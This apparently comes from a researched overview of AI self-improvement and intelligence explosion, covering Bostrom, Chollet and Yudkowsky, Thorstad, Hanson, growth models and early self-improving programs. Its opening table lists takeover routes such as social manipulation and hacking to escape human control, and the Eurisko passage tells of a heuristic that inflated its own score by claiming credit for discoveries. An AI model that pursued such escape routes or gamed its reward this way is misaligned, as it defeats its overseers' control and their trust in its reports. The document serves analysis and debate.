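Bostrom's 2014 book lists six "superpowers" that would be useful to an AI system trying to gain power. One of them, intelligence amplification, corresponds to Chalmers's example of programming. According to *Superintelligence 8*, the reading group's summary of the chapter, an ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. The first two columns below follow that summary, and the third shows how each ability might lead back to self-improvement.

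| Capability | What a system could use it for | How it might lead to self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Raising its own intelligence | Directly |
| Strategising | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition | By planning how to use the other abilities |
| Social manipulation | Winning support, influencing decisions and escaping human control | By persuading human researchers to improve it |
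| Hacking | Stealing money, hardware and infrastructure, and escaping human control | By taking the computing power that AI research requires |
| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance or space transport | By producing better chips, or inventions to sell |
| Economic productivity | Making money | By paying for researchers and computers |

Bostrom treats intelligence amplification differently from the other five capabilities because a system that is good enough at it can make up for whatever else it lacks. *Superintelligence* says that such a system could build new mental skills as needed, including empathy and political acumen, which people don't usually expect from computers. In Bostrom's account of how an AI system might take over, the intelligence explosion therefore comes early. The system first becomes the main force behind its own improvement and gains the missing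 capabilities in the process. It starts making long-term plans against its makers only after that.

A system could also use other skills to bring about an intelligence explosion. A participant in the *Superintelligence 8* discussion agreed that intelligence amplification looks the most important of the six but doubted that it was the only one that could start an explosion. An extraordinarily persuasive system could get human AI researchers to do the work, and one that was good at business or hacking could raise the money to hire them. Another participant imagined a program that could only trade shares but did so well enough to own a large part of the world's wealth, and could then hire people to produce the explosion. Someone objected that the world would shut the stock markets before allowing one trader that much control, which seems a fair point about extreme cases.

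Milder cases don't require scheming. AI companies sell access to their models and spend part of the income on developing better ones, so economic productivity already feeds back into AI research. Even an AI system that can't program could therefore contribute to its own improvement, which complicates any plan to keep AI systems away from AI programming. All these indirect routes still lead to AI research, whether humans or machines carry it out, so self-improvement remains just as central even though programming ability is less special as a starting point.

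Bostrom also assumes that more intelligence brings correspondingly more power, and the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to this in a review of the book. Bostrom argued that a fairly small increase in brain size gave humans their dominance over other animals. Davis answered that much larger increases earlier in evolution had no such effect, so a superintelligence might have as much power over us as a human has over a mouse, or only as much as an elephant has over a mouse. His objection concerns how much the system could do in the world once it had become more intelligent, not the feedback loop itself.

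### Objections to the possibility

The best-known criticism of the whole idea is the essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) by François Chollet, who created Keras, a widely used programming library for neural networks. Yudkowsky answered it passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

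Chollet mainly argues that intelligence always depends on its surroundings. A brain works with a particular body, environment and culture, and he doubts that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days. Children who grow up without human contact never acquire language. If intelligence depends on all this, improving the brain alone can't raise it without limit. Chollet also cites the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats random chance on average across all possible problems. He concludes that general intelligence doesn't exist.

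The theorem proves less than that, because nearly all of the possible problems it averages over have no pattern that anyone could learn, while the real world is full of patterns. Yudkowsky uses coin flips to illustrate how one method can be more general than another. One predictor always gives heads a 73 per cent chance, which is ideal for one particular coin and bad for most others. Another learns from the flips it has seen. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives heads a chance of about two in three, and it does well with any biased coin. A human does even better by also noticing repeated sequences, such as one head followed by two tails. The argument for an intelligence explosion requires only this relative kind of generality.

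Yudkowsky accepts that every mind needs some experience of its environment but denies that it must need a lot. Human players built up their knowledge of Go over many generations, and in 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero surpassed all of it after three days of playing against itself. This is a good answer, at least for Go, to the claim that a machine has to absorb human culture first. It is weaker evidence about science or AI research, because Go has fixed rules that a computer can simulate perfectly and every game ends with a clear result.

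Chollet also argued that if the brain determined what a person can achieve, those with the highest IQs would solve problems that everyone else thought hopeless and end up running the world, which they don't. Yudkowsky replies that human brains all share one design and differ very little in size, so the range among humans tells us almost nothing about what other designs could do. Studying the cleverest chimpanzee wouldn't show whether humans could reach the Moon. This seems to refute the idea that the cleverest human marks an upper limit, though it doesn't show how far above us the limit is. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had stopped near the upper limit. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* examines one possible limit, the difficulty of predicting complicated events, and finds that it isn't a very meaningful limit on what AI could do.

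Chollet's best point is that no individual human could build an AI system without the books, computers and colleagues that civilisation provides, and he sees no reason why an individual AI system should do better. This is the gap in Good's argument, which moves from the abilities of individual humans to the design of machines. Yudkowsky answers with a chess game in which Garry Kasparov alone beat thousands of players who discussed their moves online, which suggests that large groups often combine their abilities badly. But that is only one game, and in most of science large groups have achieved more than individuals. A better answer is that AI systems don't have to work individually. Thousands of copies can work alongside human researchers and use the same books and computers. Chollet's point therefore counts heavily against a lone machine rewriting itself in isolation, but much less against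 an AI company automating its research.

One part of the essay is out of date. Chollet wrote that AI systems were hyperspecialised in tasks such as playing Go or classifying images, but general-purpose models now both write software and prove theorems. In a later interview, *François Chollet: Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he said that recursive self-improvement is "absolutely a real thing", though he rejects the idea that it leads to an intelligence explosion.

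### Objections to the speed

Chollet expects bottlenecks to prevent an intelligence explosion. He points out that many systems already help to improve themselves, such as robots that build better robots and armies whose conquests give them the means to conquer more. None has improved explosively, he argues, because when one part of a system improves, another part starts to hold it back. His main example is science. He thinks physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the half-century before, despite far better tools and many more physicists.

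Chollet's critics interpret the same history differently. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *On the impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), agrees with Chollet that intelligence alone seldom gives people great influence, but thinks scientific progress has been accelerating because scientists use its results to make more progress. Yudkowsky points to the world economy, which has grown exponentially although every input to it could have become a bottleneck. He mostly agrees with Chollet about recent science but blames human bureaucracy, which he wouldn't expect to slow down a single AI system, though he offers little evidence for that. The disagreement is hard to settle because there is no accepted unit of scientific progress, and progress that looks steady on one scale can look accelerating on another.

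Writers disagree about whether human thinking limits the pace of AI research now. Chollet wrote that our brains have never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Bostrom had taken the opposite view in a short 2009 essay, also called *Superintelligence*, where he described human brain power as arguably the "chief rate-limiting factor" in the development of civilisation. Yudkowsky guesses that if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster but still had to run their experiments on ordinary computers, progress might speed up fiftyfold. If the computers were a thousand times faster and the researchers stayed the same, he guesses it would speed up at most fivefold. But if experiments limit progress more than thinking does, faster AI researchers will spend most of their time waiting for results.

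Thorstad makes the most careful case against rapid growth in machine intelligence. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence exists and that machines may approach the human level, but he questions whether growth could then keep accelerating until they far surpassed us. He thinks a claim this unusual needs unusually strong evidence, and that its supporters haven't provided it.

Part of Thorstad's case is that ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easiest fish are caught first. Each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling from 1971 to 2014, but only because companies put vastly more people and money into the research as its productivity fell by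 a factor of eighteen. Thorstad argues that this decline comes from the problems rather than the people working on them, so handing the research to machines would not stop it.

He adds that a single slow step can limit the speed of a whole process. If AI makes nine-tenths of the work almost instantaneous and the remaining tenth takes as long as before, the whole process runs only ten times as fast. New chips also require mines, factories and power stations. Transistors are already so small that physics limits how much further they can shrink.

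Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence rises much more slowly than computing power. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had kept pace, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent, and few people would say they have. He cites a survey of chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration, which found that exponential growth in computation produced only linear gains in performance.

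The same historical record undermines Bostrom's argument for a fast explosion. Bostrom expected progress to depend on the effort put into improving AI and on how strongly the problem resists that effort, which he called "recalcitrance". To show that recalcitrance might fall as systems improve, he supposed that computers had doubled in capability every eighteen months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad rightly replies that the effort was far from constant, so the record shows the problem getting harder.

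Thorstad's other arguments are more open to dispute. Several of the performance measures use scales that make large gains look small. Chess and Go ratings, for example, are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. More recently, Genewein and colleagues cite an international review of AI safety that found progress accelerating on many AI tests, which suggests faster than linear growth over time. But these tests measure particular tasks, and no one has shown how to convert their scores into the clear measure of general intelligence that Thorstad asks for.

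Falling research productivity isn't decisive either, because the amount of research can grow too. If more efficient AI lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, the extra researchers may or may not outweigh the growing difficulty of the problems. The equations in the next section show when they would. Even the tenfold limit in Thorstad's example of the slow step would allow a decade's research in one year.

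Another question is how long growth must last. As a caution, Thorstad cites researchers who fitted a curve to world population growth in 1960 and found that the population would become infinite in 2026. Ord accepts that any such curve must eventually fail, but argues that a model can be useful over a limited range. If AI capability levels off only after rising many thousandfold, an explosive curve could describe most of the rise correctly. Thorstad allows that diminishing returns might not prevent a few large steps beyond current knowledge.

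This objection is stronger against some claims than others. Thorstad calculates that if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, which he regards as too slow for what most writers mean by an explosion. It would be fast enough for Chalmers, who allows decades. Thorstad's objections are about how fast and how far self-improvement would go, and he says explicitly that he isn't trying to prove a rapid explosion physically impossible. But if returns diminished steeply enough, self-improvement might stop well short of superintelligence, in which case its speed would hardly matter.

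### Hanson's case for shared progress

The economist Robin Hanson accepts that AI could transform the world but doubts that one system or company would do it alone. In a 2008 blog debate, later published as a book, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over whether a single project could improve itself fast enough to overtake everyone else combined. Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, whose tools would improve one another until the company dominated the economy. He asked why investors should believe such a plan when real companies buy most of their tools from others and sell their own improvements.

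Hanson's real-life example was Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory developed the computer mouse in the 1960s. Engelbart had his team build tools that would help it build better tools. The team's ideas turned out to be very important, but they spread through the computer industry, and the laboratory never pulled ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson thinks most progress is like this, with many small improvements coming from many places and innovators usually gaining more by trading them than by keeping them secret. He also expects an AI system's abilities to come mainly from a large stock of knowledge and skills, not from a single brilliant insight into its design that would give one project an enormous lead.

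AlphaGo Zero counts against the part of this argument about accumulated knowledge. It had a simpler design than its predecessor and learned from no human games, yet it played far better. Today's language models fit Hanson's view more closely, since they learn from an enormous amount of human writing. The range of companies involved also fits his view, because the recent achievements that Genewein and colleagues list come from at least three developers: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

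Whether this continues may depend on how quickly each company's own research speeds up. Ord warns that recursive self-improvement would widen the gap between the leader and a rival a few months behind, because companies would make much more progress in a few months than they do now. A company could also keep its best research systems for its own use, so that competitors couldn't copy them. Hanson's economic reasoning is strongest while companies earn more by selling their best models than by using them privately.

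Even so, Hanson has suggested elsewhere that cheap artificial workers could cut the time the world economy takes to double from well over a decade to a few months, or even a few weeks. He disagrees with Yudkowsky mainly about who would control the process. In Hanson's version, AI still improves AI, but the improvement happens across a whole economy of competing firms, and no single firm could stop it by slowing down.

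## Mathematical models of the feedback loop

Bostrom's 2014 book models the rate at which a system's intelligence rises as optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the effort that people or the system itself put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve.

Suppose an AI system does all the work of improving itself, so that optimisation power rises in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel and intelligence increases by the same amount every year. If recalcitrance falls, growth is faster than exponential. We can't use the ratio of optimisation power to recalcitrance to predict which of these will happen, because neither quantity has a unit of measurement. More recent models, mostly by economists, use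 quantities that can at least be estimated, such as the number of researchers and the computation needed to train an AI system.

### The standard model

Many of these models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how technology advances. In the notation that Ord uses, it is:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology. In models of AI it usually stands for algorithmic efficiency, so A doubles when a developer needs half as much computation for the same performance. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is how fast A is rising. L is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) is a constant for the productivity of each researcher.

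The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress speeds up as researchers are added. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some researchers duplicate each other's work or lose time coordinating. Economists call this the "stepping on toes" effect.

The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, the problem Thorstad raised in his objection about the overfished pond. If β is 0.4, each doubling of A cuts the percentage growth from a given research effort by about a quarter.

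Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, δL^λ/A^β. This is close to Bostrom's ratio, with research effort in the numerator and difficulty in the denominator. If the number of human researchers is fixed, A^β keeps rising while L^λ stays the same, so growth slows. Steady growth therefore requires a growing number of researchers.

AI could supply them. Suppose AI systems have become as good at research as people and do all of it. The number of AI researchers that a company can run then depends on its chips and on how efficiently each researcher uses them. In symbols, L = CA, where C is the computing power the company devotes to research. Doubling the efficiency doubles the workforce on the same chips. Putting CA in place of L gives:

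dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C is fixed and only software improves, the percentage growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ exceeds β, each gain in efficiency adds more research effort than is needed to offset the extra difficulty, and the growth rate rises. If they are equal, growth is exponential. If β is larger, A still rises, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

In this model, A measures how cheaply a company can run its AI researchers, not their intelligence. Ord therefore calls the result a "labour explosion" and regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

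### A worked example

Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. In this model, each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before it.

| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 | λ = β | λ = 0.4, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 10.4 months | 12 months | 13.8 months |
| Third doubling | 9.1 months | 12 months | 15.8 months |
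| Fourth doubling | 7.9 months | 12 months | 18.2 months |
| Total gain after five years | About 180-fold | 32-fold | 16-fold |
| Time for ten doublings | 5.8 years | 10 years | 20.2 years |

In the left-hand column, the doubling times shrink by the same proportion each time, so infinitely many doublings take a finite time, about 93 months. The model therefore reaches infinite efficiency in a little under eight years, at a point mathematicians call a singularity. Nobody expects real efficiency to become infinite, so the model must stop being accurate before then.

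The three columns are similar at first. The time for the second doubling differs from 12 months by less than two months in every column, and current measurements of efficiency are far too imprecise to detect that. By the time the difference was obvious, efficiency might have risen many times over.

### Two quantities called r

Two well-known works combine λ and β into a single number, r, but define it differently. Ord's r is the exponent in the final equation, 1+λ−β. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, 2025) defines r as the number of times software doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. In the notation above, that is λ/β.

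With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, Ord's r is 1.2 and Eth and Davidson's is 1.5. With the values swapped, they are 0.8 and about 0.67. Both exceed 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, so either can be used to tell whether growth accelerates, but they can't be used interchangeably to calculate how fast. Someone who mistook Eth and Davidson's 1.5 for Ord's exponent would expect the second doubling in the example to take 8.5 months instead of 10.4.

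Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, illustrates its version with imaginary AI researchers who each write one paper a month. The first doubling of efficiency takes one researcher two papers, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, then just over one, and the infinite series of doublings finishes after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates as long as each doubling needs less than twice as much research as the previous one.

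### Estimates of the return to research

Eth and Davidson's r is useful because researchers can estimate it before AI does any of the research, by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the human research effort has grown. The research group Epoch AI did this for image recognition and arrived at a central estimate of 1.4. The range was wide, from 0.8 to 2.4, so the data don't rule out a fizzle. Forethought also reports Epoch's central estimates for four less relevant fields:

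- 0.8 for computer chess
- 1.1 for linear programming, a type of optimisation problem
- 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs
- 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem

A later analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r at between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) calculated that if r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half.

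Epoch's image-recognition estimate measures effort by the number of researchers in the field, but those researchers may also have gained much more computing power over the same years. If some of the progress came from the extra computing, the estimate overstates the contribution of people, and a larger AI workforce on the same chips would achieve less than the estimated r implies.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, count computing as part of research effort. When growth is steady, the return to research equals the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency divided by that of effort. They assume effort triples every year, since staff numbers and chips have both grown at roughly that rate. They assume efficiency also triples every year, which gives a return of 1, exactly on the dividing line.

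But estimates of the gain in efficiency vary a great deal. The sixfold figure that Genewein and colleagues cite comes from a December 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues, who compared models across many benchmarks. Dividing each published estimate by the same threefold growth in effort gives the following returns:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the estimate covers | Implied return |
|---|---|---|
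| 1.5-fold | Pretraining of small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining at the largest scale | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | Pretraining of language models | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of development | 1.1 |
| 6-fold | Recent models across benchmarks | 1.6 |
| 10-fold | All stages of development | 2.1 |

The lower figures leave out everything after pretraining, including reinforcement learning, so they probably understate total progress. The higher ones rely on uncertain estimates of how much computation companies have used since 2024. On balance, the evidence suggests a return above 1, but not strongly enough to predict acceleration with confidence.

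### Why infinite growth is unlikely

A company has to design, train and test a new system before the system can contribute to research. The standard model leaves out this delay and assumes that every small gain feeds back into research immediately. Ord shows that the delay, which he calls the generation time, changes what kinds of growth are possible.

If A grows continuously at a rate equal to its own square, it reaches infinity in a finite time. If the gain instead arrives once per round, an A that starts at 1 becomes 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. A grows very quickly but is still finite after any number of rounds, so if each round takes six months, A is finite at every date.

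Ord's theorem says that two conditions are necessary for a vertical asymptote and that together they are sufficient:

- The generation times must add up to a finite total, even over infinitely many rounds. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about completing infinitely many steps.
- A must grow without limit as the rounds continue.

Growth has a vertical asymptote only if the rounds of improvement take a finite total time and their gains add up without limit. Exceeding one condition can't make up for failing the other. If the rounds take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, their total time grows without limit, so there is no asymptote however much each round adds. If the rounds shrink only slightly faster than that, even tiny gains can be enough, provided their sum also grows without limit. An asymptote therefore depends far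 more on shortening the rounds than on getting more out of each one.

The simplest case that meets both conditions is the series behind Yudkowsky's "speed explosion", which Ord takes from Solomonoff's 1985 work. AI systems speed up the computers they run on, so each doubling of computing speed takes half as long as the last. If the first takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months and so on, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

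Now suppose that each doubling must take at least three months, perhaps because factories need that long to make a new chip. The first four doublings take 3.75 years, after which speed doubles every three months and so grows sixteenfold each year. Speed reaches 512 times its original level at the end of year five and never becomes infinite.

Each round of self-improvement seems almost certain to take some minimum amount of time. Chan and colleagues report that a training run can take three months or more. Ord points out that an AI system can rewrite its scaffold in seconds, but that the scaffold is only a small part of what makes it good at research. Those gains would probably run out quickly if the model stayed the same. Ord therefore takes the default form of explosive growth to be faster than exponential for a while, but without an asymptote.

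In one plausible course, growth starts out exponential, as it already is with human researchers. As AI takes over more of the work, each round of improvement gets shorter and the growth rate rises, so growth is faster than exponential. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, AI research is running at machine speed and growth is exponential again, but at a much higher rate. Growth eventually levels off as the technology nears some limit.

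Measurements over a limited period cannot show whether an asymptote is coming, because the theorem depends on how the rounds behave in the long run. If some measure of AI grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, the standard model would suggest an asymptote. But if the monthly rate kept rising by ten percentage points, the measure would be about 310 times higher after a year and would never reach infinity.

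### The compute bottleneck

The standard model also leaves out the chips needed for experiments. It treats research as pure thought, but AI researchers have to test their ideas by training models. If thought can't replace these experiments, extra AI labour adds little.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, replace labour in the equation with a combination of labour and research computing. The elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace the other, and so determines how much an intelligence explosion depends on chips. The higher σ is, the more researchers can make up for a shortage of chips by thinking harder about which experiments to run, and at zero they can't make up for it at all.

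The table below shows how much effective research effort rises if the AI workforce grows while the supply of chips stays fixed. It assumes that labour and computing start out equally important.

| σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 1,000 times the labour | When growth accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No change | No change | Only if ideas get easier to find |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times | Only if ideas get easier to find |
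| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times | If half of λ exceeds β |
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | About 330 times | If λ exceeds β |

For any σ below 1, research effort has a ceiling, however much labour is added. In the second row the ceiling is double the starting level. Acceleration would then require ideas to get easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, because it would mean that even a constant number of human researchers could produce an explosion. With σ at 1, the values from the worked example no longer produce acceleration, since half of 0.6 is less than 0.4.

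To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to changing prices between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this gives a σ of 2.58, which means labour and computing are good substitutes and the bottleneck is weak.

The second version assumes that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the company's best model. The models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each unit of computing got cheaper. The estimate of σ in this version is −0.10. σ cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers contribute nothing without extra experiments.

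So the same data support opposite conclusions, and the data are poor. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate for the same company and year, in which about 90 per cent of research and development computing went to experiments and only 10 per cent to final training runs. The two figures may use different definitions. An error in the assumed ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

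Chan and colleagues think that whether limited computing power would slow the feedback loop depends on whether small experiments can show what will work in large models. Researchers can already extrapolate from very small models in some cases, and they may get better at it, but some ideas that improve a small model don't improve a large one. Forethought suggests that more efficient algorithms would let a company run more experiments on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu reply that better algorithms also make the company's best model more powerful, so the number of experiments it can run at that level doesn't change. Their reply holds only if experiments need to be run at the level of the best model, which is still disputed.

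Chips could also limit which algorithmic advances are useful. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that many advances help only when a company trains very large models. In an extreme case, a better algorithm is useless until the company has the computing power to exploit it, so a software explosion would soon stall without more chips. A more hopeful explanation, which they also offer, is that companies expected to keep building larger models, so their researchers had little reason to look for methods that work well on a fixed number of chips.

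### Limits on working in parallel

Even with unlimited chips, a million AI researchers might not be able to work productively on the same problem. The standard model allows for some waste through the exponent λ, but it assumes that each doubling of the workforce speeds up progress by the same proportion. With λ at 0.6, a billion times as many researchers would make progress about 250,000 times as fast.

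Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds it implausible that adding researchers can speed up progress without limit. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, build them and test them, usually several times over. AI research also has steps that must happen in order. Some calculations in a training run need the results of earlier ones, and extra chips let a company start more runs without finishing any single one sooner.

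Trammell therefore adds a quantity he calls parallelisation technology to the model. It covers whatever helps researchers divide work and combine the results, such as software for coordinating teams of AI agents. Progress depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the means of using them together. If parallelisation technology improves as fast as the workforce grows, the standard result still holds. If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the technology being researched, an explosion still happens, but later. If it improves more slowly still, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

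AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with everything the existing ones know. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-off jump in how many can work together. A company could test this by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time and seeing when extra agents stop helping. Trammell also expects automation to cause an explosion eventually, but he mainly argues that nobody can predict its timing from historical growth rates alone.

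### Loops through chips and money

The models above assume a fixed supply of chips, but AI can also help to design better chips, and the money it earns can pay for more of them. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates that the software loop has about a 50 per cent chance of sustaining acceleration on its own, compared with about 65 per cent for improvements in chip technology and about 80 per cent for growth in chip production. The two hardware loops are slower than the software loop because they depend on factories.

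In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) combine such loops in one model. Research in one part of the economy makes research in other parts more productive, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. They conclude that growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if no single loop is strong enough alone. In Cunningham and colleagues' version, the loops' contributions add up, and the total has to exceed 1. If the software loop contributed 0.7 and two economic loops contributed 0.2 each, the total would be 1.1 and growth would accelerate.

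In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that automating all software research and just 5 per cent of the work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. Ord's theorem suggests reading this as a prediction of very fast growth within that time, not of an actual asymptote. Davidson and colleagues also find that tasks which resist automation don't prevent the explosion if the automation of other tasks advances quickly enough, but the model has to assume how quickly it will advance.

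Software improvements alone might still produce a lot of progress. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden guess there is about a 60 per cent chance that a software explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would fit in more than ten. These odds are judgements informed by a model, and the model's inputs are as uncertain as the estimates of r.

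### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues examine whether AI progress is already self-sustaining, meaning that it would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and chips stopped growing. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. On their figures, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. If the return to research is 1, those 4.5 points would have to roughly double a company's research effort to keep the loop going, an increase of about 15 per cent per point.

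Researchers roughly estimate that engineers' output actually rises by 9 per cent for each point that AI models gain. They assume that AI tools made no difference to engineers' output in early 2025 and had quadrupled it by 2026, as staff at Anthropic reported in a survey, while the company's models gained 16 points. They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger.

This conclusion depends on the assumption that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, which sets the threshold at 15 per cent. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, the return to research is about 1.6 and the threshold drops to between 9 and 10 per cent, barely above the estimated gain of 9 per cent. If it rises tenfold, the threshold is about 7 per cent and the loop would already be self-sustaining.

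Other errors have the opposite effect. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and human labour is only one input to research, so quadrupling engineers' output would less than quadruple total research effort. Research effort has probably also grown faster since companies began using coding agents widely, which would lower the estimated return. Their conclusion is therefore probably right for the whole period, but the average could hide a stronger effect from the latest models.

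A self-sustaining loop would not necessarily lead to superintelligence either. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter elsewhere in the economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the loop to continue. AI systems might keep improving at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, but improve much more slowly at everything else. In a similar point about efficiency, Ord argues that even with unlimited computation, present methods might not produce a system that does well at tasks where nobody can score the answers reliably. After an explosion in A, the system would then still lack the breadth that superintelligence requires, unless it also discovered better ways to learn.

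## Programs built to improve themselves

The equations in the previous section describe how fast a feedback loop would run if it existed. Researchers have been building small versions of this loop for more than forty years. Their programs differ mainly in what each could change about itself and how it selected which changes to keep.

### Eurisko

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat developed Eurisko at Stanford University in the late 1970s and early 1980s. The program applied heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as looking at extreme cases of a promising idea. It stored these heuristics in the same form as the concepts they worked on, so one heuristic could rewrite another, or itself. Each heuristic had a numerical "worth", which rose when it contributed to a valuable discovery, and the program spent more time on heuristics with a high worth.

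Eurisko's best-known success was in Traveller, a science-fiction game in which players design fleets of warships on a fixed budget. One of its fleets won a national tournament in 1981, and another won in 1982 after the organisers changed the rules. But Lenat had regularly reviewed the program's results and thrown out the bad ideas, and he gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit.

The program had much less success with its own heuristics. One heuristic reached a very high worth by finding valuable discoveries and adding its own name to the list of their creators. Lenat and his colleague John Seely Brown later attributed part of the difficulty to the length of the code. In Lenat's earlier program for mathematics, a random change to a short piece of code often produced another meaningful mathematical idea, but heuristics needed longer code, and random changes to it mostly produced nonsense.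 Lenat came to believe that a program needed far more knowledge before it could discover much by itself, and in 1984 he began building a database of common sense by hand.

### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program designed never to make a bad change to itself. The program starts with ordinary code for acting in its environment, a proof searcher, and axioms that describe its hardware, code, environment and goal. The goal is usually to collect as much reward as possible over the program's remaining lifetime.

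The searcher looks for a rewrite and a proof that making the rewrite now would achieve more of the goal than leaving the code alone and continuing to search. When it finds both, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace any part of the program, including the searcher. Because a rewrite has to be better than waiting for a better one, Schmidhuber could prove that every accepted rewrite is the best available, given the axioms and the way the machine searches.

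The proof requirement also explains why the Gödel machine has remained theoretical. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so even a machine with unlimited computing power would have to ignore some useful changes. A real machine would also have to ignore any change it couldn't prove useful with the time and memory it had.

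The larger practical problem is the axioms. Suppose a programmer gives a coding agent a new tool for running tests. Whether the tool helps depends on how the agent's language model learned to use tools, and a tool that suits one set-up may confuse the agent in another. Nobody knows how to derive the answer from axioms about billions of weights, but the programmer can easily find out by trying the tool. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a feasible version of the idea came only with agents based on powerful language models. Those agents test their changes instead of proving anything about them.

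### AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero could change only its weights, and it judged a change by the results of its games. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), it learned enough to outplay the conventional chess program Stockfish while examining about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. *Learning to Play* (2026) calls it surprising that one architecture could master chess, shogi and Go, since programmers had previously built a specialised program for each.

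However, getting better at chess did not make AlphaZero better at designing neural networks, so the loop never improved AlphaZero's own design, and its gains levelled off.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

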